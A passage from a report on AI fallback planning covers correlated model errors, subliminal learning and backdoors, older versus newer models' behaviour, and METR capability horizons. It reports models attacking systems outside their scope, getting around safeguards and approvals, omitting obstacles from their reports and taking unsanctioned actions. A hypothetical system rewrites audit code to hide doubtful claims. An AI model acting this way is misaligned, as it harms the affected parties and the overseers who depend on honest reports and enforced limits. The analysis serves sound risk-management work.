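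An organization can do something similar by *sending the fallback a share of the daily work*. An insurer might give 5 per cent of its claims to the earlier model, and Opus 4.8 is already used regularly to answer flagged requests from Fable 5. The drawbacks are that some customers get the weaker system when the better one is available, and staff have to maintain two sets of prompts and connections. If Knight had kept sending Power Peg a few small orders, it would have discovered the missing counter in 2005, probably at a modest loss. But handling a small share of the work is little evidence that the fallback can handle all of it. If the insurer withdrew its main system, the earlier model's workload would rise twentyfold, and a sudden increase in load brought down Amazon's database.

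The organization can also *run the fallback alongside the main system* and compare their answers while using only the main system's. This protects customers from the weaker system, but the organization pays for the same work twice. Someone also has to examine the differences, because two letters to a customer can differ in every sentence and both be acceptable. The fallback must be unable to act, or the insurer could pay a claim twice. NASA's backup ran alongside the main computers, but the crew first turned it on 20 minutes before launch. If they had turned it on when the main computers started, 30 hours earlier, the engineers might have had time to restart everything without delaying the flight.

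A *rehearsed switch* tests things a partial trial can't, such as whether the fallback can carry the full load and whether the organization can switch back. Amazon could have turned off all its caches during a quiet hour, with engineers ready to turn them back on, and gradually added servers until the database slowed. Knight could have tried its rollback on test orders that carried the new flag. The SEC noted that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter.

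Rehearsals also carry risks. In October 2011 Knight ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data to quote prices. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Rehearsals can also be too predictable. After the crash of flight 447, the BEA recommended regular practice in flying by hand and recovering from a stall, including at high altitude, but it warned that pilots who know the scenario in advance don't experience the surprise of a real failure. Staff drills have the same limitation if everyone knows the date.

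*Holding a local copy* protects an organization if its supplier retires a model or loses its connection. The organization downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own computers. It then has to pay for hardware, security and people to operate it, and it can't choose Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights. A local copy of the data would have helped Amazon in 2001. If each web server had kept the previous day's delivery speeds in a simple file, it could have shown slightly old figures without querying the database.

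But a local copy becomes unreliable like any other fallback if nobody uses it. Power Peg was on Knight's own servers the whole time. An organization that won't regularly test an old system would often do better to delete it and plan to stop work when the main system fails, provided the work can wait. Knight had intended to delete Power Peg, and had installed the replacement code on seven of its eight servers.

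## Does the fallback share the fault, and do people understand it?

A fallback that starts promptly and can carry the full load is still useless if it makes the same mistake as the main system. People who recommend older automation usually assume that it doesn't have the fault that led to the main system's withdrawal, and that staff understand it better. Researchers have tested both assumptions, with mixed results.

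A fault that the fallback shares with the main system matters more when that fault is the reason for the withdrawal. An insurer that withdraws its main system for misreading certain policy clauses gains nothing from a fallback that misreads them too. If it loses the main system to an outage instead, it can accept that fallback, because it was satisfied with the main system's work the day before.

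### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California, working separately, write the same program from one specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student's version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests.

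Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases if their failures had been independent. They did so on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

For an organization choosing a fallback, the results for particular pairs of programs are more useful than the total. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Program 20, from California, was right in 99.9 per cent of all cases but failed in all 323 of those. It would therefore have been worthless as a fallback for program 8. Program 24, also from California, never failed on the same case as program 8. Both Californian programs had passed their 200 tests, so the test results did not reveal this difference.

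About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several mistakes that others also made. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than the rest, so different people go wrong in the same places. Another possibility was that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones.

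The experiment covered one task and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that having several versions is useless. Some supporters of the method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared faults.

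A fallback that solves the problem in a different way is more likely to be independent. The hospital pharmacy's reordering rule, for example, doesn't forecast demand, so it can't repeat an AI system's forecasting error. But if both systems rely on the supplier delivering within four days, a strike could cause both to fail.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where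 most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often. Meta built Llama 3.2 90B, which can read images, on the text-only Llama 3.1 70B. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time, so falling back from the newer model to the older would rarely have changed the answer in those cases. Changing supplier doesn't guarantee different errors either. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 per cent of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

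These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong. An organization also needs to know how often the fallback fails when the main system does. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure that helps with this, called error consistency. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

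κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a main system and its fallback are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the observed figure is 91 per cent, κ is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions, so the fallback fails on 55 per cent of the questions the main system gets wrong. An independent fallback would fail on only 10 per cent of them. The fallback's overall accuracy is 90 per cent in either case, so the shared errors can't be detected from that figure alone.

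Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to factor in each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. An old, weak model's errors may therefore overlap less with those of the newest models, which is an advantage in a fallback, but the old model also makes more errors.

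Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice tests, which are unlike most office work. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated 20 firms that each picked one of these models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the overlap in rejections is reasonable, because some applicants suit a job better than others. But someone whom the main system wrongly rejects can't count on a second model to decide differently.

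When models make similar mistakes, it is also harder to use one to check another. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. One large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate. An organization that uses an AI model to judge whether its fallback is fit for use may therefore get too favourable an answer.

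### Traits that pass from one model to another

A test that catches wrong answers may miss a hidden preference. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats, though neither the instruction nor the word "cat" was in its training data.

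According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student shared a base model, the model from which a developer makes more specialized versions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two unrelated model families. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding from preferences to skills and to backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. A student became better at counting letters after training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for a comparison model whose teacher lacked the skill.

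Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a common base isn't necessary for subliminal learning but makes it much stronger. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97 per cent of the students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any comparison model did. In those cases, the median rise in the probability of naming it was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their training data in different orders, the figures were 19 per cent and less than one percentage point.

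It is unclear how far these results apply to the models that organizations use, partly because a small model's preference for bears is very different from a hidden aim in a large model. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile and report that it disappears when researchers retrain all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues saw it even with full retraining.

The findings still suggest that a model trained on the main system's answers is a poor fallback if the main system is suspected of having harmful aims. Some organizations may train a small model this way to have a cheap copy on their own computers. That copy may have learned the same aims, even if the organization removed suspicious answers from the training data. A model finished before the main system existed can't have learned from it, though both could have inherited the same trait from a common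 base model.

### Whether earlier models behave better

Evidence from 2026 conflicts on whether falling back to an older model brings better behaviour. In September the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of three OpenAI models in a simulated environment, with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

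These figures count completed attacks, so the older models may have done better partly because they were less capable. In another AISI exercise, the models had to break into a well-defended simulated network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An organization benefits from a model that can't do serious damage, whatever the reason, but lack of skill doesn't show that the model would respect limits on a task it could do.

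GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. The gap between the models might have been smaller if a person had been there to say no. AISI warned that the models might behave differently if they noticed they were in a simulation.

OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra raised 34 serious flags (about one per 1,600 tasks) and Sol raised 73 (about one per 740), according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra did, however, search for passwords and keys more often. These results are compatible with AISI's, because everyday coding and a security exercise give a model different opportunities to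 misbehave. A software firm should probably give more weight to the coding results, though they come from the company selling the model.

Later releases did not improve steadily. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In both cases, an organization had some reason to prefer the previous version.

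Earlier models have also been involved in real incidents. During one AISI security exercise, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use their open internet connection, and AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. Claude models also broke into three organizations' systems during Anthropic's own tests, partly because a misconfiguration had left a test environment connected to the internet. In both incidents, part of the fault lay outside the model, so switching to an earlier model would not have removed that part.

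Some older models are also easier to misuse. In 2025 Anthropic tested several OpenAI models and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily complied with dangerous requests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Both companies stressed that such tests were artificial. The US State Department moved its chatbot to GPT-4.1 in 2026. The model's readiness to comply may matter little in an internal tool that only staff can use, but it would be a serious weakness in a service open to the public.

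### What the withdrawn system leaves behind

Bringing back an earlier model changes only the model. An AI agent that has worked for months may have written code, saved notes for later use, changed settings and created accounts, all of which remain after the switch. Socket reports that in the simulation of OpenAI's coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra altered a script to get around a safeguard, added users directly to a database, and scheduled an automated job after turning off approval of individual actions. Replacing the model afterwards would not have reversed these changes.

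Suppose an insurer's main system has handled claims for six months when staff notice that it has been approving doubtful claims from three repair firms. They replace it with an earlier model the same day. Before each claim, the earlier model reads the withdrawn system's notes, including one that the three firms don't need to send photographs. The withdrawn system had also raised the threshold for review by an adjuster from $2,000 to $20,000. A job it scheduled still releases payments every night through an account it created. It had also rewritten the program that picks claims for audit, which now leaves out the three firms.

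The earlier model has no fault of its own here, but it approves the same claims, and the audit finds nothing wrong. If staff notice the problem, they may conclude that the earlier model shares the fault and withdraw that model too.

A clean restoration would take several steps:

1. Staff stop every scheduled job and cancel every account, password and key that the old system held or could have read.
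2. They work out when the trouble began, using logs that the old system could not alter.
3. They rebuild the code, settings and prompts on fresh machines, from copies made before that date.
4. They lock away the old system's notes and give the fallback only documents that came from customers, repair firms and staff.
5. They decide which permissions the fallback needs, instead of copying those the old system had.
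6. They review each change made since that date, such as a new type of policy, and restore only those they can justify.
7. They test the fallback on past claims with known correct decisions, including some from the three repair firms, before letting it pay anyone.

The second step may be impossible if the fault was subtle or the logs are incomplete. The insurer would then have to go back to before the system's first day and lose six months of changes. The sixth step needs people who can read code and know the business, and the insurer may have let them go. It could ask another AI model to do the review, but that model might miss the same things.

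Much of this work is easier to do in advance. Engineers who use the Simplex architecture isolate the fallback so that the main system can't overwrite it. An insurer could likewise keep its fallback's rules, notes and accounts where the main system can't access them. A rule-based program needs this protection as much as an earlier model does, because a program with sound rules will still approve the wrong claims if someone has changed its limits.

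### Knowing how a system works and knowing its record

People who say they understand an older system may mean that they know how it works or that they know how it has performed. A pharmacist who knows the rule "order when stock falls to 350 boxes" can predict what the rule will do even on a day unlike any before. An insurer that has used Claude Opus 4.8 for months can say how often the model misreads a handwritten date, but can't tell from that record how it will handle a new type of claim.

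A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each case has the same chance p of causing a serious failure, the probability of handling n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after 30,000 claims without a serious failure, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000. If it handles a million claims a year, that still allows for up to 100 serious failures annually.

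Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical testing can't establish the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. They add that experiments can't show at that level that separately written programs fail independently. Most organizations need far less reliability, so a record of past performance is more useful to an insurer than to an aircraft manufacturer. Estimating reliability from a record also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, so a model's record on simple claims doesn't justify the same confidence in how it will handle complex ones.

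Someone can understand how a system works without knowing whether it is still set correctly. The pharmacist can predict exactly when the rule will place an order, but she can't tell from the rule whether 350 boxes is still the right number.

### Whether people catch more errors in a simple model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people are better at spotting the mistakes of a simple model whose workings they can see. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. The researchers varied how many facts the model used, such as floor area and number of bathrooms, and whether participants could see its formula or only its prediction.

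Participants who saw a formula with few facts were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual flat, they were less likely to notice and correct it than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers thought the extra information had probably overloaded the people who saw the formula.

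*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), a related study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, found that explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. Neither study involved trained staff working with a system they had used for years, and such staff might do better. Still, an organization shouldn't assume that its adjusters will catch a program's errors just because they have its rules on a card beside them. Having the program flag unusual claims would be safer, because the adjusters would know where to look.

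### XCON's 6,200 rules

XCON, DEC's program for configuring computers, shows how growth can affect people's understanding of a rule-based system. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes an early version that drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical computer fitted together. According to Middlesex University, DEC had earlier tried and failed to write a conventional program to configure computers, and XCON saved it $25 million a year.

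Each rule had a condition and an action. When a partly finished configuration met the condition, the program carried out the action, which changed the configuration and could make other rules apply. An engineer could read any single rule, but to predict its effect she also had to know what other rules might have done beforehand. The 6,200 rules form more than 19 million pairs that could in principle affect each other, though most never would.

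The rules also kept changing. About half of them changed each year by Soloway's figure, which means roughly 3,100 changes a year, or 12 every working day. An engineer who understood the whole program in January would have had to study it constantly to still understand it in December. DEC still knew how accurate XCON had been, and relied on it largely because it had usually worked. Organizations now rely on earlier AI models for the same reason.

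### What people know about each fallback

| Fallback | How it works | Its record | Faults it may share with the main system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small verified program | Engineers can work out what it will do | Often short, if it has seldom run | A mistaken specification, altered settings |
| Large rule base | Specialists can read each rule but struggle to predict the whole | Good while staff maintain it | Wrong or outdated business rules |
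| Earlier model | Nobody can reliably work out what it will do | Months of use, mostly on familiar cases | A common base, the same wrong answers, the old system's notes |
| Another company's model | Nobody can reliably work out what it will do | Little within the organization | Many of the same wrong answers |
| Narrow tool | A programmer can usually check it | Good if staff use it daily | Errors in the data it reads |
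| People | Managers can ask for reasons, which may not be the real ones | Known only if someone has measured it | Misunderstandings of the same difficult rules, habits picked up from the main system |

The table includes people because a human fallback may not be independent of the system it replaces. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the programs failed together because people working separately had made the same mistakes. Two adjusters can misread a badly written clause in the same way, and an adjuster who learned the job by approving an AI's suggestions may have learned its errors too.

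An organization that withdraws its main system for a known kind of mistake can keep a file of cases that the system got wrong and run each possible fallback on them to see whether it shares the fault. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, testing on program 8's failures would have ruled out program 20 at once and shown that program 24 was a good choice. The test takes little effort, and it is a more direct check for shared faults than comparing leaderboard results or supplier names.

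If an organization suspects its main system of hidden aims, it may have no file of cases that would reveal them, because nobody knows which cases those are. An earlier model's good record is weak evidence that it has no hidden aims, since the main system may have had a good record too. A small program that engineers can fully check offers much stronger assurance, provided the main system has never been able to change it.

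## What is kept and how much capability is lost

The program that engineers can check most thoroughly may leave most of the work undone, while an earlier model may do nearly all of it but with more mistakes. To choose between them, an organization has to know which parts of its work each fallback would do as well as the current system, and how much capability it would lose on the rest.

### What goes first

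Falling back to an earlier model preserves the most capability. An earlier model handles about as many requests in a day as the main system and makes most routine decisions the same way, but it has more trouble with long tasks and with coordination between tasks. Suppose a water main bursts and forty households in one street claim on their insurance the same morning. If the main system can see all the claims, it might spot the common cause, send one surveyor and bill the water company, while an earlier model might settle each claim competently without connecting them.

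A rule-based program works fast and treats identical cases the same way, but it can't handle unusual cases or anything customers explain in their own words. Narrow tools keep individual steps quick, but a clerk has to transfer information between steps.

When human staff take over from automation, they can still handle unusual cases and coordinate by talking to one another. They work more slowly and get less done, and that loss grows as an organization hands more work to machines. At OpenAI, the work done by coding agents rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The researchers could not do that much extra work by hand.

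Whether records stay continuous depends mostly on where the main system kept them. If it wrote each decision and the reasons for it into the claims database, any fallback can continue from there. Manual operation can create a new gap in the records, because someone has to type in the paper notes later. Until then, the database shows claims settled by hand as open, and the main system might pay them again if it returns too early.

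### Time horizons

For earlier models, researchers have a rough measure of what goes first. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at METR, a Californian group that tests AI models, introduced the *50 per cent time horizon*. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time:

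p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore doesn't necessarily work for two hours. A task has to be one connected piece of work, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, an insurer's day consists of thousands of short tasks, however many staff it would take to do them.

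### Going back six months or a year

If the horizon doubles every D days, a model d days older has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(d/D). In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated D at 131 days for models released since 2023 and at 89 days for those released since 2024.

| Doubling time | Six months back divides task length by | A year back divides it by |
|---|---|---|
| 131 days | 2.6 | 7 |
| 89 days | 4 | 17 |

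These factors describe a trend, but an organization switches between two particular models. METR's January table lists horizons of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 121 minutes for OpenAI's older o3. Going back from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5, about three and a half months older, would have divided the horizon by 1.5. Going back to o3, about seven months older, would have divided it by 2.6, less than the 3.2 that even the slower trend predicts. For an organization that stayed with Anthropic, going back to Opus 4, about six months older, would have divided it by 3.2.

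The individual figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. *how to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that METR's data contained only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that mattered for the leading models of 2025.

In March, METR (2026) also reported that a penalty in its fitting method had mistakenly made the curves too shallow. Removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed older ones less. The correction slightly reduces the estimated loss from going back to an older model. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20 per cent and o3's stayed the same, the ratio between them would be 2.1 instead of 2.6. The trend barely changed, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the corrected doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days.

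Newer models have been harder to measure because they can do most of METR's tasks. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to about 7 hours. A separate set of machine-learning tests gives a similar rate of progress. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, Opus 4.6's horizon is 2.6 times that of GPT-5, which was released six months earlier. Those horizons rely on a language model's guesses of how long people would need.

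In November 2026, METR published an assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, it found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model six months older can finish tasks about a third as long, and a model a year older can finish tasks about a tenth as long. Most of the human times behind these figures are estimates.

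Progress may also be speeding up. METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If so, a six-month-old fallback would be about as far behind as a year-old one used to be. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

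### Why short tasks suffer less

A fallback model with a horizon ten times shorter can still do more than a tenth of the work. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so two models that differ greatly on day-long tasks can be almost equal on five-minute ones. According to figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5's horizon on METR's original task set was 137 minutes and o3's was 92 at a 50 per cent success rate. At 80 per cent, their horizons were 25 and 20 minutes.

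Those two points determine each model's curve, which gives the first two columns below. The last two columns show a hypothetical main system with a 12-hour horizon and a fallback that is a year older and has a horizon one-seventh as long. Both are assumed to have a β of 0.8, which is about the value for GPT-5.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5 | o3 | Invented main system | Invented fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
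| 5 minutes | 94% | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| 2 hours | 53% | 44% | 81% | 47% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 18% | 58% | 23% |

An organization whose work consists of five-minute tasks could switch from GPT-5 back to o3 and hardly notice. In this hypothetical example, o3 would still do 92 per cent of the tasks correctly. But the failure rate would rise from 2 per cent to about 8 per cent, so the staff who deal with failures would have four times as many.

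The curve is a poor guide to exact failure rates on short tasks. METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, which the curve doesn't predict. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short. An organization that cares about the difference between 98 and 92 per cent success would have to measure the rate on its own past cases.

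### Real work

METR's tasks come mostly from software and cybersecurity, and have clear goals and results that a computer can score. METR has found similar growth in other fields, including self-driving, but from very different starting levels. Lee notes that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that their goals may change along the way. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks. An earlier model may therefore lose the ability to coordinate work sooner than its horizon suggests.

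OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete its own researchers' tasks. Since March 2026 the success rate has risen from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Going back to the March agents would therefore have lost half of the successes on the shorter tasks and nearly two thirds on the longer ones. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

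In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of tasks that models can complete at work. Using internal data from Google and OpenAI, he estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and broken tools. Projections from METR's chart were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those projections implied.

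If Naam is right, an organization that falls back loses less capability than METR's trend suggests, because it can't lose long tasks that its main system never did reliably. Some of the measured ability may not be real either. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on METR tasks longer than eight hours.

On some open-ended work, though, falling back to an earlier model can lose all of the newer model's capability. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made very fast. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved none, since their apparent gains were random noise. A research team that fell back to either of these older models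 would have had to find further improvements itself.

Falling back may lose little capability in work that needs a lot of judgement, because people still do that work. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design tests its researchers could use, and none was good enough. A newer model can even be worse at part of the job. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted.

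OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's members or 30 per cent of its computing power. These people use agents far more than most office workers, so an insurer's staff would probably give up less. Any organization can easily estimate its own loss by asking its staff the same question.

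### The cost of a local copy

An organization that wants to run a fallback on its own computers has to choose from models with public weights, which usually trail the best commercial ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that these models caught up with the leading ones after about three months on average. Under METR's two trends, a three-month lag shortens the tasks a model can complete by a factor of about 1.6 or 2.

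The three-month figure applies to the best open models, many of which need a rack of expensive processors. Two months earlier, Epoch had estimated that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months before. A firm that runs its fallback on one such card loses a factor of 2.6 to 17 in capability, depending on the lag and the trend assumed.

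A stored copy also falls further behind over time. If the firm downloads an open model that is three months behind and doesn't replace it for a year, the gap grows to 15 months. On the slower trend, the copy can then do tasks only one-eleventh as long as the main system can. It will still do the short tasks it did when the firm downloaded it, but staff will have become used to giving the main system longer ones, so more of their work will be beyond the copy.

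### Where simple models do as well

A rule-based system has no time horizon, because it can do only the tasks its programmers wrote it to do. It does some of those as accurately as any other system. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data is a table of meaningful facts, such as age, income and number of previous claims.

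One of her examples is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from a county in Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that may use more than 130 facts. (A computer found the three rules by searching the data, so they are a simple learned model. Once written down, they work like any other rule.)

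Neither model is very accurate, which helps to explain the tie. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on chance and unrecorded events, so a more complex model can be only slightly more accurate. Rudin reasoned that when data are this noisy, many different models fit them about equally well, and at least one of these is likely to be simple.

More recent comparisons favour complex models somewhat. In 2025 Nick Erickson and colleagues published TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables of real-world data. Programs that combine many small decision trees were still among the strongest, while plain linear formulas ranked near the bottom. The same year Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, beat well-tuned tree programs on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

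These results don't refute Rudin, because a ranking shows which method does best but not by how much. An insurer could measure the difference by running both kinds of model on its claims from last year. At 50,000 claims a day, even a gap of one percentage point would affect 500 claims daily. A tree program might be a good compromise because it runs on an ordinary office computer, though it is harder to inspect than three rules.

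All of these methods need their input in a table. They can't read a letter about a leaking roof, judge a photograph of the ceiling or write the reply, and turning letters and photographs into table entries may have been much of the main system's job. Rules can settle many of the insurer's claims if the claim form has separate boxes for the date, cause and cost, but almost none if it has only one large box for describing what happened.

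### An insurer with 50,000 claims a day

A hypothetical insurer receives 50,000 claims a day and has 200 staff, who can each settle 25 a day by hand, or about one every 19 minutes. Its rules can settle 60 per cent of claims, and an earlier model can settle 90 per cent. Its narrow tools would triple each person's output by cutting the time per claim to about six minutes.

| Fallback | Settled by machine | Settled by staff | Left unsettled each day |
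|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0 | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| Rules and people | 30,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Rules, narrow tools and people | 30,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Earlier model and people | 45,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Earlier model and people, remaining claims take twice as long | 45,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because the claims a model can't settle are likely to be the hard ones. The rules would also leave the hard claims unsettled, so the second and third rows are probably too optimistic as well.

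No single fallback clears the queue, and even the earlier model has to be used alongside the staff. With tools but no rules, the staff would settle 15,000 claims and leave 35,000. The remaining queue would be 15,000 if they had the rules but not the tools, and 5,000 if they had both.

Some layers overlap, however. The 60 per cent of claims that the rules can settle are mostly easy ones that the earlier model could settle too. Applying the rules before the model might therefore not shorten the queue, but the insurer could still use them if the model failed.

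The backlog also grows with every day of the withdrawal. Fable 5 was out of service for 18 days in June 2026. In an outage that long, falling back to rules and people would leave 270,000 claims waiting, more than five full days' intake. The insurer might accept this fallback for an afternoon's outage but not for a legal ban.

Counting only the backlog makes the earlier model look better than it is. Suppose the main system decides 1 per cent of claims wrongly, the rules and people 2 per cent each, and the earlier model 3 per cent. The main system then makes 500 mistakes a day. People alone make only 100, because they decide so few claims. Rules, tools and people together make 900 and leave 5,000 claims waiting. The earlier model and people together make 1,450, on the optimistic assumption that they clear the queue.

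Some of those mistakes return to the staff as complaints. If every customer with a wrong decision complained, and each complaint took as long as a new claim, the staff would spend more than a quarter of their day on complaints. About 1,400 new claims a day would then go unsettled, and the queue would return. Mistakes in the customer's favour would produce no complaints, and the insurer might not notice the losses for months, whereas it can easily count the claims in a queue.

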